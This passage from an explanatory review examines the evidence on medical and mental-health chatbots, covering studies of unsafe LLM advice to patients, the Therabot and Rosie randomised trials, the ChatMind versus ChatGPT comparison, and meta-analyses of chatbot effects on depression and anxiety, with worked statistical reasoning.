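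Written rules suited this job because the questions were few and staff could change them whenever official guidance changed. But developers mostly published numbers of users, messages and screenings, which don't measure how many infected people a bot missed or how many healthy people it kept at home. Measuring those errors would have required test results for both the people the bot cleared and those it flagged, and tests were scarce in spring 2020. Even a bot that asked every question correctly would have missed the many infected people who had no symptoms.

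There was little earlier evidence. Milne-Ives and colleagues finished their literature search in November 2019, just before the pandemic, and only six of the 31 studies they found involved triage or clinical decision support.

### Asking a general-purpose chatbot

A large language model has no fixed list of diseases and no written rule for deciding how urgent a case is. It can answer any medical question, even one that omits the most important fact.

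In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024 and collected 888 answers. The questions were short and practical, like search-engine queries, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply, and "unsafe" if following it could harm the patient.

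| Model | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | Between Claude and Llama |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The most common fault was failing to ask for information the answer depended on. When asked how to clear mucus from a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water and soup without asking the child's age, even though water can kill a young baby. When a parent asked about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o did not check whether the object could have been a button battery, which needs emergency removal.

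Draelos and colleagues calculate that even a 5% rate would mean more than 2 million unsafe answers a month in the United States. Given the number of questions they assume, this estimate is probably too high, because they tested only requests for advice and left out less risky factual questions. Only one physician rated each answer, so some ratings may reflect personal opinion. The team also scored only the first reply, though a real patient might have later mentioned that the child was three weeks old.

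In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues let people hold the whole conversation with a chatbot. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of its kind in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They had to name possible conditions and choose among five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine.

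Given the full scenario and tested without participants, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and in only seven of those did the user add more symptoms later. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants did not include it in their answer. A model typically suggested about two conditions. Only a third of all the suggestions were correct, and users were not good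 at telling which.

Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so a newer model would have to ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly to help users much more.

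Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that the first independent safety analysis of OpenAI's health service found it unreliable in some emergencies and in some conversations about suicidal thoughts.

### Why simulated patients are easier

Microsoft reported a much better result in Science in October 2026, in a paper that accompanied Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from The New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

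This is strong evidence that AI can outperform individual physicians at diagnosing from a case file. In a simulated case, though, the system gets a clear answer to every question and the result of any test it orders. A patient at home may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or stop replying, and cannot order a scan. The simulation also ends once the system names the disease, when a patient would still have to decide whether to go to hospital that night.

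Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients can stand in for real ones by repeating their study with language models playing the participants. The models named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants had. They also did well in different scenarios from the humans, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find the conversations most likely to go wrong.

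Google has begun testing its own system with real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%, and the study had no comparison group.

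Microsoft plans a similar step at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This would test whether the system can get the facts from a real patient. A trial like Bean and colleagues', but with participants who are actually ill, would be needed to test whether people at home make safer decisions after using it.

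## Therabot and Rosie: generative chatbots in randomised trials

Bean and colleagues' participants only imagined being ill, but other researchers have run randomised trials in which people used a generative chatbot for their own problems over weeks or months. The results of two of these trials seem to conflict. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, reduced depression more than a waiting list did. Rosie, which answers questions about pregnancy and babies, made no difference to depression or anxiety after a year.

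### Building Therabot

Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began work on Therabot in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. More than 100 people have since spent about 100,000 hours on it.

In Hepburn's interview *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson describes three ways to turn a general language model into a therapist. The most common is to write instructions, called a prompt, that tell the model to act as a therapist. A developer can also attach documents, such as a treatment manual. The software looks for passages close in meaning to the user's message and adds them to the prompt before the model replies. Both methods leave the model unchanged.

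The Dartmouth team instead used fine-tuning, further training an existing model on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The training software shows the model part of a therapy conversation, compares the model's predicted next words with those in the example, and slightly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make it more likely to produce the example's words. After many adjustments, the model tends to reply as the therapist in the examples would, even without detailed instructions. Jacobson thinks prompting is probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies.

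The trial used Falcon and Llama 2, models that anyone could download and adapt. Valley News (2026) reports Heinz as saying that the team trained its own model from scratch, but this conflicts with Jacobson's account. The team apparently created the training conversations from scratch, not the model. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, research assistants wrote these conversations. The published paper calls them "expert-curated", so clinicians may have checked or selected them without writing them all.

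The conversations teach CBT, including newer forms that put more emphasis on accepting difficult feelings. Suppose a user avoids parties because she fears being judged. Therabot might explain that fear usually fades if she stays in the situation, help her list situations from least to most frightening, and suggest starting with a short chat with a neighbour. The model receives the conversation history with each new message, so Therabot can later ask how the chat went.

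The team also trained Therabot to keep a professional distance. If a user writes "I love you", it asks what makes the user feel that way instead of returning the affection. The team chose a cartoon robot as its avatar to remind users that they are talking to a machine.

### The staff who watched the conversations

A separate classifier checks for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence, and dangerous drug use or eating-disorder behaviour. It is meant to distinguish a plan to die from thoughts of death with no intention of acting on them, but it sometimes raises an alarm over the latter. According to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, an alarm makes a crisis button flash, with links to the emergency services and two crisis lines, and a member of staff calls or texts the user. Therabot keeps talking to the user in the meantime because, Jacobson reasons, someone who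 refuses to phone a helpline may still be willing to talk to the chatbot.

During the trial, staff read every message to and from Therabot in near real time rather than relying on the classifier. They saw each reply only after Therabot had sent it, so they could correct a bad reply but not prevent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

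About 101 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If each message got one reply, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That rate is low, but a public service with 100,000 similar users would need about 13,000 corrections and 15,000 safety interventions over the same period.

The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a team of people. Staff probably did not cause much of the average improvement in symptoms, because at least 73 of the 101 users had none of these 28 interventions. Their effect on safety could be much larger. If a staff member found help for someone in danger, the trial cannot show what would have happened with the software alone. Jacobson expects later trials to rely more on the classifier and less on people reading every message, since constant reading would make the service hard to expand. The 2025 results would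 not show that this less supervised version was safe.

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes how Slingshot, which makes the generative therapy chatbot Ash, used a language model to search 20,000 real conversations for a high risk of suicide or self-harm. The model flagged 800, of which Ash's own classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found another 80 high-risk conversations that the classifier had missed. Ash had still responded appropriately in 77 of those 80.

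The company's analysis counts only the other three as failures, or 0.38% of the 800. This is a reasonable measure of Ash's replies but a poor measure of the classifier, which missed 80 of at most 536 high-risk conversations, or about 15%. Staff who relied on the classifier to page them would not have known about any of those 80 people.

### Four weeks with Therabot

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 US adults through online advertisements. Of these, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many were in more than one category. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed, but the registry entry shows that they qualified through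 questionnaires. The researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or psychosis.

Researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app sent its users daily prompts for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next four. The results below come from *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal on the British research blog The Mental Elf. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

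| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in PHQ-9 with Therabot | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
| Fall in PHQ-9 on the waitlist | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Effect size for anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Effect size for weight concerns | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The difference in depression was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. Dividing the four-week difference by the spread of the changes, about 6.1 points, gives a moderate effect size of 0.58. The other two effects are large by the usual convention, but their ranges are wide, and the true effect on weight concerns at eight weeks could be close to zero. The researchers measured anxiety with the GAD-Q-IV questionnaire, so the result cannot be converted into GAD-7 points.

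Dartmouth advertises reductions among Therabot users of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages include any improvement users would have made without Therabot. Over four weeks, the drop in the waitlist group's depression scores was 43% as large as the drop in the Therabot group's. If the groups started with similar scores, Therabot accounted for about 29 of the 51 percentage points.

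Participants used Therabot far more than patients in the London trial used Wysa. About 95% of those offered Therabot used it, on an average of 24 days and for just over six hours in total. The centre's summary gives these as four-week figures, but the most frequent user was active on 60 days, so they must include the unprompted weeks as well. Only seven of the 210 participants left the study over the eight weeks, so missing data are a much smaller problem than in most chatbot trials.

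Users also rated their working alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients in other studies rated theirs with a therapist. This comparison has the same weakness as Woebot's, since nobody saw a therapist as part of the trial. Participants rated Therabot's similarity to a real therapist at an average of 4.9 out of 7. Heinz told Valley News that some participants seemed disappointed when the trial ended, and that the team now ends each study with a formal hand-off.

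The trial's main limitation is its waitlist control. The researchers tried to contact both groups equally, but they could not give people on a waitlist six hours of conversation or the expectation that it would help. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. The trial is good evidence that using Therabot for a month is better than waiting, but not that the CBT caused the difference. Heinz and colleagues recommend a trial with an active control and another comparing Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

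About 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment, but random assignment makes this unlikely to explain the difference. Who volunteered is a bigger concern, because around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI study may like chatbots more than the average patient.

### Where Therabot is in 2026

The public cannot use Therabot. In August 2026, Valley News reported that it existed only in approved research studies and that Heinz could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market. Heinz doubts that the FDA will ever approve it, because the agency is used to products that do not change. Two apps called Therabot are available, but neither is connected with Dartmouth. One analyses uploaded chat logs for relationship problems, and the other is a subscription wellness app with mood tracking.

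Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring the chatbot into use. Jacobson has worked on licensing the technology from Dartmouth and finding investors and managers, according to Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026). In July 2026, Therabot was in beta testing, and several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

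One of the new studies tests Therabot-CALM, a version for people with cannabis use disorder who also have depression or anxiety. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression* lists a planned enrolment of 15. The researchers interview participants about the design, adjust the chatbot, and then give it to them for four weeks. With so few people and no control group, the study can show whether participants like the app and can use it, but not whether it reduces their symptoms or cannabis use. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry still lists the study as recruiting.

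The Freeman's *US researchers seek to legitimize AI mental health care* reported that the team also planned to compare Therabot with conventional therapy. No results appear to have been published by December 2026. Any new trial may use a different version of Therabot, because the team replaces the underlying models as better ones come out. The training conversations stay the same, which Jacobson says keeps the chatbot's behaviour fairly consistent. That is plausible for its general style, but a new model could still make different mistakes in a crisis.

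### Rosie

Rosie gives health information to pregnant women and new mothers. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed it with a five-year, $3.7 million federal grant, according to Maryland Today's *$3.7M NIH Grant Supports Development of Chatbot to Help New Moms, Babies*. They designed it with and for women of colour. A user might ask whether a rash is normal or how often a newborn should feed. *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers* lists the chatbot's other features: a page of common questions, videos, a discussion forum and daily health tips timed to the baby's due date or birth date. Rosie was not designed as a course of therapy, though better information might reduce a new mother's worry.

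The main trial appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2026. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Norell and colleagues enrolled 400 people who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. All were from racial or ethnic minority groups, and 47% were Black. The researchers randomly assigned half to Rosie and half to a book club that sent them a children's book every month, then followed both groups for a year.

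| Rosie compared with the book club at 12 months | Difference or ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.10 points higher | −0.77 to 0.96 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.23 points lower | −1.05 to 0.59 |
| Moderate to severe anxiety | 1.06 times as common | 0.61 to 1.83 |
| Moderate to severe depression | 1.28 times as common | 0.70 to 2.36 |
| Emergency department visits | 1.20 times the rate | 0.83 to 1.74 |

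The groups also did not differ significantly in postpartum check-ups, use of effective contraception or sleep.

The interval for depression excludes an average benefit of much more than one PHQ-9 point. It is less informative about people who were depressed, because few participants can have had many symptoms. The median starting score was 2 on the GAD-7 and 3 on the PHQ-9, so at least half the participants could not have improved by the 3.5 PHQ-9 points that separated Therabot from its waitlist.

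Suppose, for example, that 10% of the participants had been depressed, that Rosie had improved their scores by 3.5 points more than the book club did, and that it had no effect on anyone else. The average difference would be:

0.10 × 3.5 = 0.35 points

This is well inside the confidence interval. The depressed group would have to make up about 30% of the sample for the trial to rule out a benefit of that size for them.

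The trial found no sign that Rosie prevented depression in people who were well at the start, though it doesn't rule this out. Moderate to severe depression was slightly more common with Rosie, but so few people had it that the interval runs from 30% less common to more than twice as common.

Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those with Rosie reported 40% more pregnancy complications than those without it (interval 2% to 92%). Norell and colleagues suggest that Rosie may have made people more aware of symptoms, or that the groups differed from the start or in how they reported problems. The difference could also be due to chance, particularly as the researchers tested many outcomes and did not find it when they analysed all the follow-ups together. It is still worth checking medical records for possible harm.

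Nearly everyone in the chatbot group asked Rosie at least one question, but the researchers paid them 50 cents per question, up to $45. Parents who used Rosie more had higher anxiety scores. Anxious parents probably ask more questions, so this does not show that Rosie made them anxious.

A small pilot of a Spanish version of Rosie also found no significant difference from a book club after three months. In *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, anxiety fell by 2.0 points among the 15 women in the Rosie group and by 1.5 among the 13 in the book club. Only the Rosie group's fall was statistically significant on its own.

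### Why the two trials don't contradict each other

| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Treat symptoms with CBT | Answer health questions |
| Participants | Adults with clinical-level symptoms | Pregnant women and new parents, mostly with few symptoms |
| Comparison | Waitlist | Monthly book club |
| Last follow-up | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| PHQ-9 difference in the chatbot's favour | 3.7 points | 0.2 points |

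The differences in the chatbots' purposes and the severity of participants' symptoms would be enough to explain the different results, even if both trials were accurate. A therapy chatbot can help people with depression even if an information chatbot does not improve the mood of people who mostly feel well. The Rosie trial is therefore not a failed replication of the Therabot trial, and Therabot's success is no reason to expect Rosie to treat depression.

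The comparison groups matter too. Norell and colleagues note that the book club, which also offered optional contact with staff, may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Getting a monthly parcel and having a reason to read to the baby could slightly improve a parent's mood. Therabot's advantage might have been smaller if Heinz and colleagues had used a similar control, but a book club seems unlikely to have removed all of a 3.5-point difference in people with depression.

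Therabot's advantage lasted for four weeks after the daily prompts stopped, which is encouraging, but nobody knows whether it would last a year. Rosie's lack of effect at 12 months does not help to answer this, because Rosie had shown no earlier benefit that could have faded.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Neither trial tested whether a specialised chatbot is better than a general-purpose one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues made this comparison in a feasibility trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, published in April 2026. Their chatbot, ChatMind, uses solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on what the person wants to change and spends little time on the causes of the problem. In each session, ChatMind asked about the problem and the user's hopes, then guided the user towards a small next step. Its developers built it from a general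 model, using prompts and extra software.

The analysis included 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 were meant to have three ChatMind sessions a week. Another 60 were meant to talk to ChatGPT just as often, for at least ten minutes at a time, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The other 43 only filled in the questionnaires.

PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than in the assessment-only group (effect size 0.47), and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (0.44). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale that also measures how much symptoms disrupt daily life. Both PHQ-9 differences are below the 3.3 points that the researchers consider the smallest change patients would notice. The difference between Therabot and its waitlist group is just above that threshold.

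ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by only 0.2 points, but this does not show that they work equally well. ChatMind could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse, and a difference at either end would be about as large as the chatbots' apparent benefit over no treatment. The researchers planned the trial to detect only a very large effect because they wanted a first estimate and a test of whether people would follow the programme.

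Seventeen of the 44 people assigned to ChatMind completed all nine sessions, compared with 38 of the 60 assigned to ChatGPT. The ChatMind app recorded each session that a user started, while people in the ChatGPT group confirmed every week that they had done theirs, so some of ChatGPT's lead could come from people overstating their use. ChatMind users also had to enter a promotional code, which may have discouraged some of them.

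The depression result is also fragile. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final questionnaire, and those who liked AI at the start were more likely to finish it. ChatMind's advantage over no treatment was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.046), even on a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the P value, putting it above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers did not correct the ChatGPT result because they had not planned that comparison.

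Some participants came from VOS, a wellbeing app with the same parent company as ChatMind, and everyone was promised free access to ChatMind afterwards. This probably attracted people who already liked such apps.

Still, if people feel somewhat better after three weeks of talking to ChatGPT, part of Therabot's benefit may come from talking to any capable chatbot about one's problems. Heinz told Valley News that there is "a big difference" between using Therabot and using ChatGPT for mental-health symptoms. The two certainly differ greatly in supervision, but it is unknown whether fine-tuning also makes the therapy work better, because ChatMind relied on prompting, which Jacobson considers the weaker method, and no published trial appears to have compared Therabot with a general-purpose model.

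Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents. ChatMind automatically directed users to helplines when it detected language about self-harm, and the ChatGPT group relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards. The paper does not describe anyone reading the conversations as they happened, as staff did at Dartmouth, so some problems may have gone unnoticed.

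## What the trials show when pooled

In individual trials, Woebot, Tess and Therabot reduced depression with effect sizes of 0.44, 0.68 and 0.58 respectively, while Wysa's NHS trial and a second trial of Tess showed no clear benefit. Most of these trials were too small to establish on their own whether chatbots reduce depression. A meta-analysis averages the results of such trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which are usually larger.

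Take two invented trials. A small one finds an effect size of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3, and a large one finds 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. If each trial's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, the average is:

(0.6 × 11.1 + 0.2 × 100) / 111.1 ≈ 0.24

This calculation assumes that both trials measure the same true effect. Chatbot trials differ in their software, participants and comparison groups, so their true effects probably differ, which statisticians call heterogeneity. A random-effects analysis allows for this by adding the estimated variance between trials to each trial's own variance. With a between-trial variance of 0.08, the weights in the example become 5.9 and 11.1, and the average rises to 0.34 because the small trial now has a larger share of the weight.

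Reviewers often report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of variation between results that chance does not explain. A prediction interval, the range that would probably contain the true effect in a new, similar trial, is easier to interpret. It is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the average effect.

### Results for depression and anxiety

Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues included only 12 studies in their 2020 meta-analysis and considered the evidence weak. A later review of 18 studies with 3,477 people found effect sizes of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) covers this review and 13 others. Some of the others found effect sizes for depression of 0.29 across a wide range of chatbots and 0.61 in young people.

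The largest recent review, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), covers 29 trials of CBT chatbots in adults with at least mild symptoms. Two reviews cover only CBT chatbots that use some form of AI: *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Du and colleagues included both rule-based and generative chatbots. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools only trials of chatbots that were at least partly generative.

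In the table, a positive number means the chatbot group improved more than the comparison group. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Studies pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 29 trials, 5,686 people | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 trials, 1,301 people | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
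| Hang and colleagues | 15 trials, 1,737 people | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.51) | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) |
| Du and colleagues | 13 trials and 2 non-randomised studies | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.48) | 0.33 (−0.03 to 0.69) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 trials, about 2,400 people | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |

The figure of 2,400 is the sum of the sample sizes Zhang and colleagues list for their 14 trials. They give a total of 6,314, more than the 5,469 people they report for all 26 studies in their review. They probably counted many people once for each outcome.

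All five reviews found an average benefit for depression, but they are not fully independent, because eight of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' review are also in Hang and colleagues'. A sixth review, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026), pooled 11 trials with 2,220 people and found an effect of 0.46, but its confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 1.02. It reports a P value of 0.01, whereas that interval implies one of about 0.1.

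That review may also contain a data error. Leaving out the 2017 Woebot trial reduced the review's I² from 87% to 60%. But the trial's published effect of 0.44 is almost the same as the review's average, so removing it should have made little difference. The review may have used a much larger effect for that trial.

The results for anxiety are weaker. Hang and colleagues estimated that two unfavourable studies were missing from the literature, and when they adjusted for this, the effect fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. The chatbots' content may be one reason. Therapists often treat anxiety with exposure, in which patients gradually face what they fear, but only one of the 15 trials in that review explicitly included it. Most of the chatbots concentrated on questioning gloomy thoughts, which suits depression better.

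Anxiety may improve more in people who also have another health problem. Gong and colleagues found an effect on anxiety of 0.41 in trials of people with additional physical or psychological symptoms, compared with 0.15 in the other trials. *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management* (2026) found an effect of 0.56 on anxiety and 0.25 on depression, whereas the effect on depression is usually the larger of the two. Perhaps some of these patients were worried about their symptoms and found it reassuring to learn how to manage them.

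### What the averages mean in PHQ-9 points

Multiplying an effect size by the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores gives a difference in points. If the standard deviation is 5.5, roughly what the first Woebot trial found, the effect of 0.26 from the 18-study review becomes:

0.26 × 5.5 ≈ 1.4 points

This is a small difference on a scale from 0 to 27. The ChatMind trial used 3.3 points as the smallest change that patients would notice. Some people may benefit more than the average, but a chatbot alone is unlikely to turn a typical user's moderate depression into mild depression.

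The effect of 0.55 in Gong and colleagues' review looks twice as large, but much of the difference may come from the way they calculated it. They compared how much each group's scores had changed, and standardised the result by the spread of those changes. People who start with high scores tend to finish with high scores, so changes usually vary less than the scores themselves. Where a trial did not report the spread of changes, the team estimated it by assuming a correlation of 0.85 between scores before and after treatment. With a standard deviation of 5.5 for the scores, the standard deviation of the changes is then:

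5.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.85)) ≈ 3.0

An effect of 0.55 then corresponds to about 1.7 points, close to the 1.4 points from the older review. In trials that reported their own figures, changes may have varied more, as they did in Therabot's, so the true average could be somewhat higher. Even so, the newer review is not good evidence that chatbots have become twice as effective.

### How much the results vary

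In Gong and colleagues' review, the prediction interval for depression runs from −0.13 to 1.23, so a new chatbot could plausibly do slightly worse than its comparison group or much better. For anxiety, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.67.

The team then removed five trials whose results were far from the average. The interval for depression narrowed to between 0.21 and 1.10, which they took as evidence that the benefit was robust. But removing the most unusual results almost always makes the rest look more consistent. The average also rose from 0.55 to 0.65, so the excluded trials were, on the whole, less favourable to chatbots. Unless those trials had errors the others did not, the wider interval from the full set of trials is the better guide.

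Small trials may also be raising the averages. Yuan and colleagues report an overall effect on depression of 0.40, but effects of only 0.25 for chatbots that retrieve their replies and 0.27 for generative ones. An overall average cannot be higher than both subgroup averages, so they must have weighted the trials differently in the two analyses. The subgroup figures are consistent with weights that assume all the trials share one true effect, which would give large trials more influence. The largest trial, with 487 adults in Malawi, found an effect of only 0.07.

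A statistical test in the same review also suggested that smaller trials had larger effects. This can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, but small trials may also recruit different people or supervise them more closely. The same kind of test did not find this pattern in Gong and colleagues' larger collection. But Zhang and colleagues estimated that clearly favourable results were about 3.5 times as likely to appear in their data as other results.

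### Rule-based and generative chatbots

The reviews do not show that generative chatbots relieve depression better than rule-based ones. Du and colleagues found an effect size of 0.27 for rule-based chatbots and 0.41 for those built on large language models, but the 0.41 comes from only three studies and has a confidence interval from −0.73 to 1.55. The gap was wider for anxiety (0.15 versus 0.71), but it was not statistically significant either.

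Gong and colleagues found slightly larger effects for rule-based chatbots than for "AI-based" ones, 0.59 versus 0.52 for depression and 0.33 versus 0.16 for anxiety. Neither difference was significant. Their AI category also includes chatbots that use AI only to interpret a message before sending a prewritten reply, so the comparison does not isolate generative AI. Only two of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' review used generative chatbots. One of them, published in 2022, tested the Chinese chatbot XiaoE for one week.

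Some of the generative chatbots in Zhang and colleagues' review offered therapy or companionship, while others explained an anaesthetic to surgical patients or helped students who were nervous about speaking English. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.30, with a prediction interval from −0.85 to 1.67. Chatbots designed mainly for social or emotional support had an effect of 0.77, while those designed for a particular task had almost no effect. The two types were designed for different users, so the difference does not show that adding friendly conversation to an information chatbot would reduce depression.

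A fairer test is to randomly assign similar people to two versions of the same chatbot, as Campellone and colleagues did with Woebot in October 2023. For two weeks, 81 adults used a version with generative features and 79 used a rule-based version with the same exercises.

| Result | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Described the user's problem correctly | 98% | 69% |
| Average bond score at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
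| Average days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The generative version was much better than the rule-based one at understanding what people wrote. Poor understanding had been the main complaint about Woebot in 2017. But users of the generative version felt no closer to it and were no more satisfied. Many participants may not have noticed which version they had, since only 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group identified theirs correctly. If they had only two answers to choose from, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

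The trial did not measure changes in depression or anxiety, so it cannot show whether better understanding leads to better treatment. It also used models from 2023, and newer ones are far more capable in conversation. A larger trial with the same design and a depression questionnaire would answer the question directly.

### The comparison group

A chatbot should look most effective against a waiting list, but for depression most of the reviews found the opposite.

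| Effect on depression compared with | Waitlist or no treatment | Book or information | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 0.49 | Included in the next column | 0.60 (all active controls) |
| Hang and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 (other active controls) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.09 (usual care) |
| Du and colleagues, rule-based only | 0.29 | 0.24 | Too few studies |

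The waitlist trials and the trials that used a book differ in other ways that could explain the pattern, so it doesn't show that a waiting list is a harder test than a book. In Yuan and colleagues' review, the five trials that used a book had between 41 and 84 participants each, and four of them recruited students or young adults. The waitlist trials included the large one in Malawi and another with 247 people in China. The table therefore partly compares small trials of young people with larger trials of other groups.

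Many of the "active controls" in these comparisons are also weak. Gong and colleagues count usual care as active, and the first Woebot trial used an e-book, which does not send regular messages as a chatbot does.

Comparing a chatbot with another conversational program is a more demanding test. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of trials in university students, found an effect on depression of 0.41 when the comparison group got little or nothing. It also pooled two comparisons between MYLO, a chatbot that asks questions to help users think through a problem, and another conversational program. MYLO did slightly worse, with an effect of −0.17 (range −0.91 to 0.58).

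Similarly, users in the ChatMind trial improved more than people who only filled in questionnaires, but hardly more than people who talked to ChatGPT. Both comparisons come from the same trial, so differences between trials cannot explain the contrast. Much of the benefit in waitlist trials could therefore come from having any responsive program to talk to, though the results for both MYLO and ChatMind are imprecise.

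### After the trial ends

Of the 27 trials in Gong and colleagues' analysis of depression, 24 lasted eight weeks or less, and 15 of those lasted four weeks or less. Only nine trials, with 1,283 people, measured depression again after treatment, usually one to three months later. At that follow-up, the effect on depression was 0.32, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.55, and the effect on anxiety was 0.19, with an interval that included zero.

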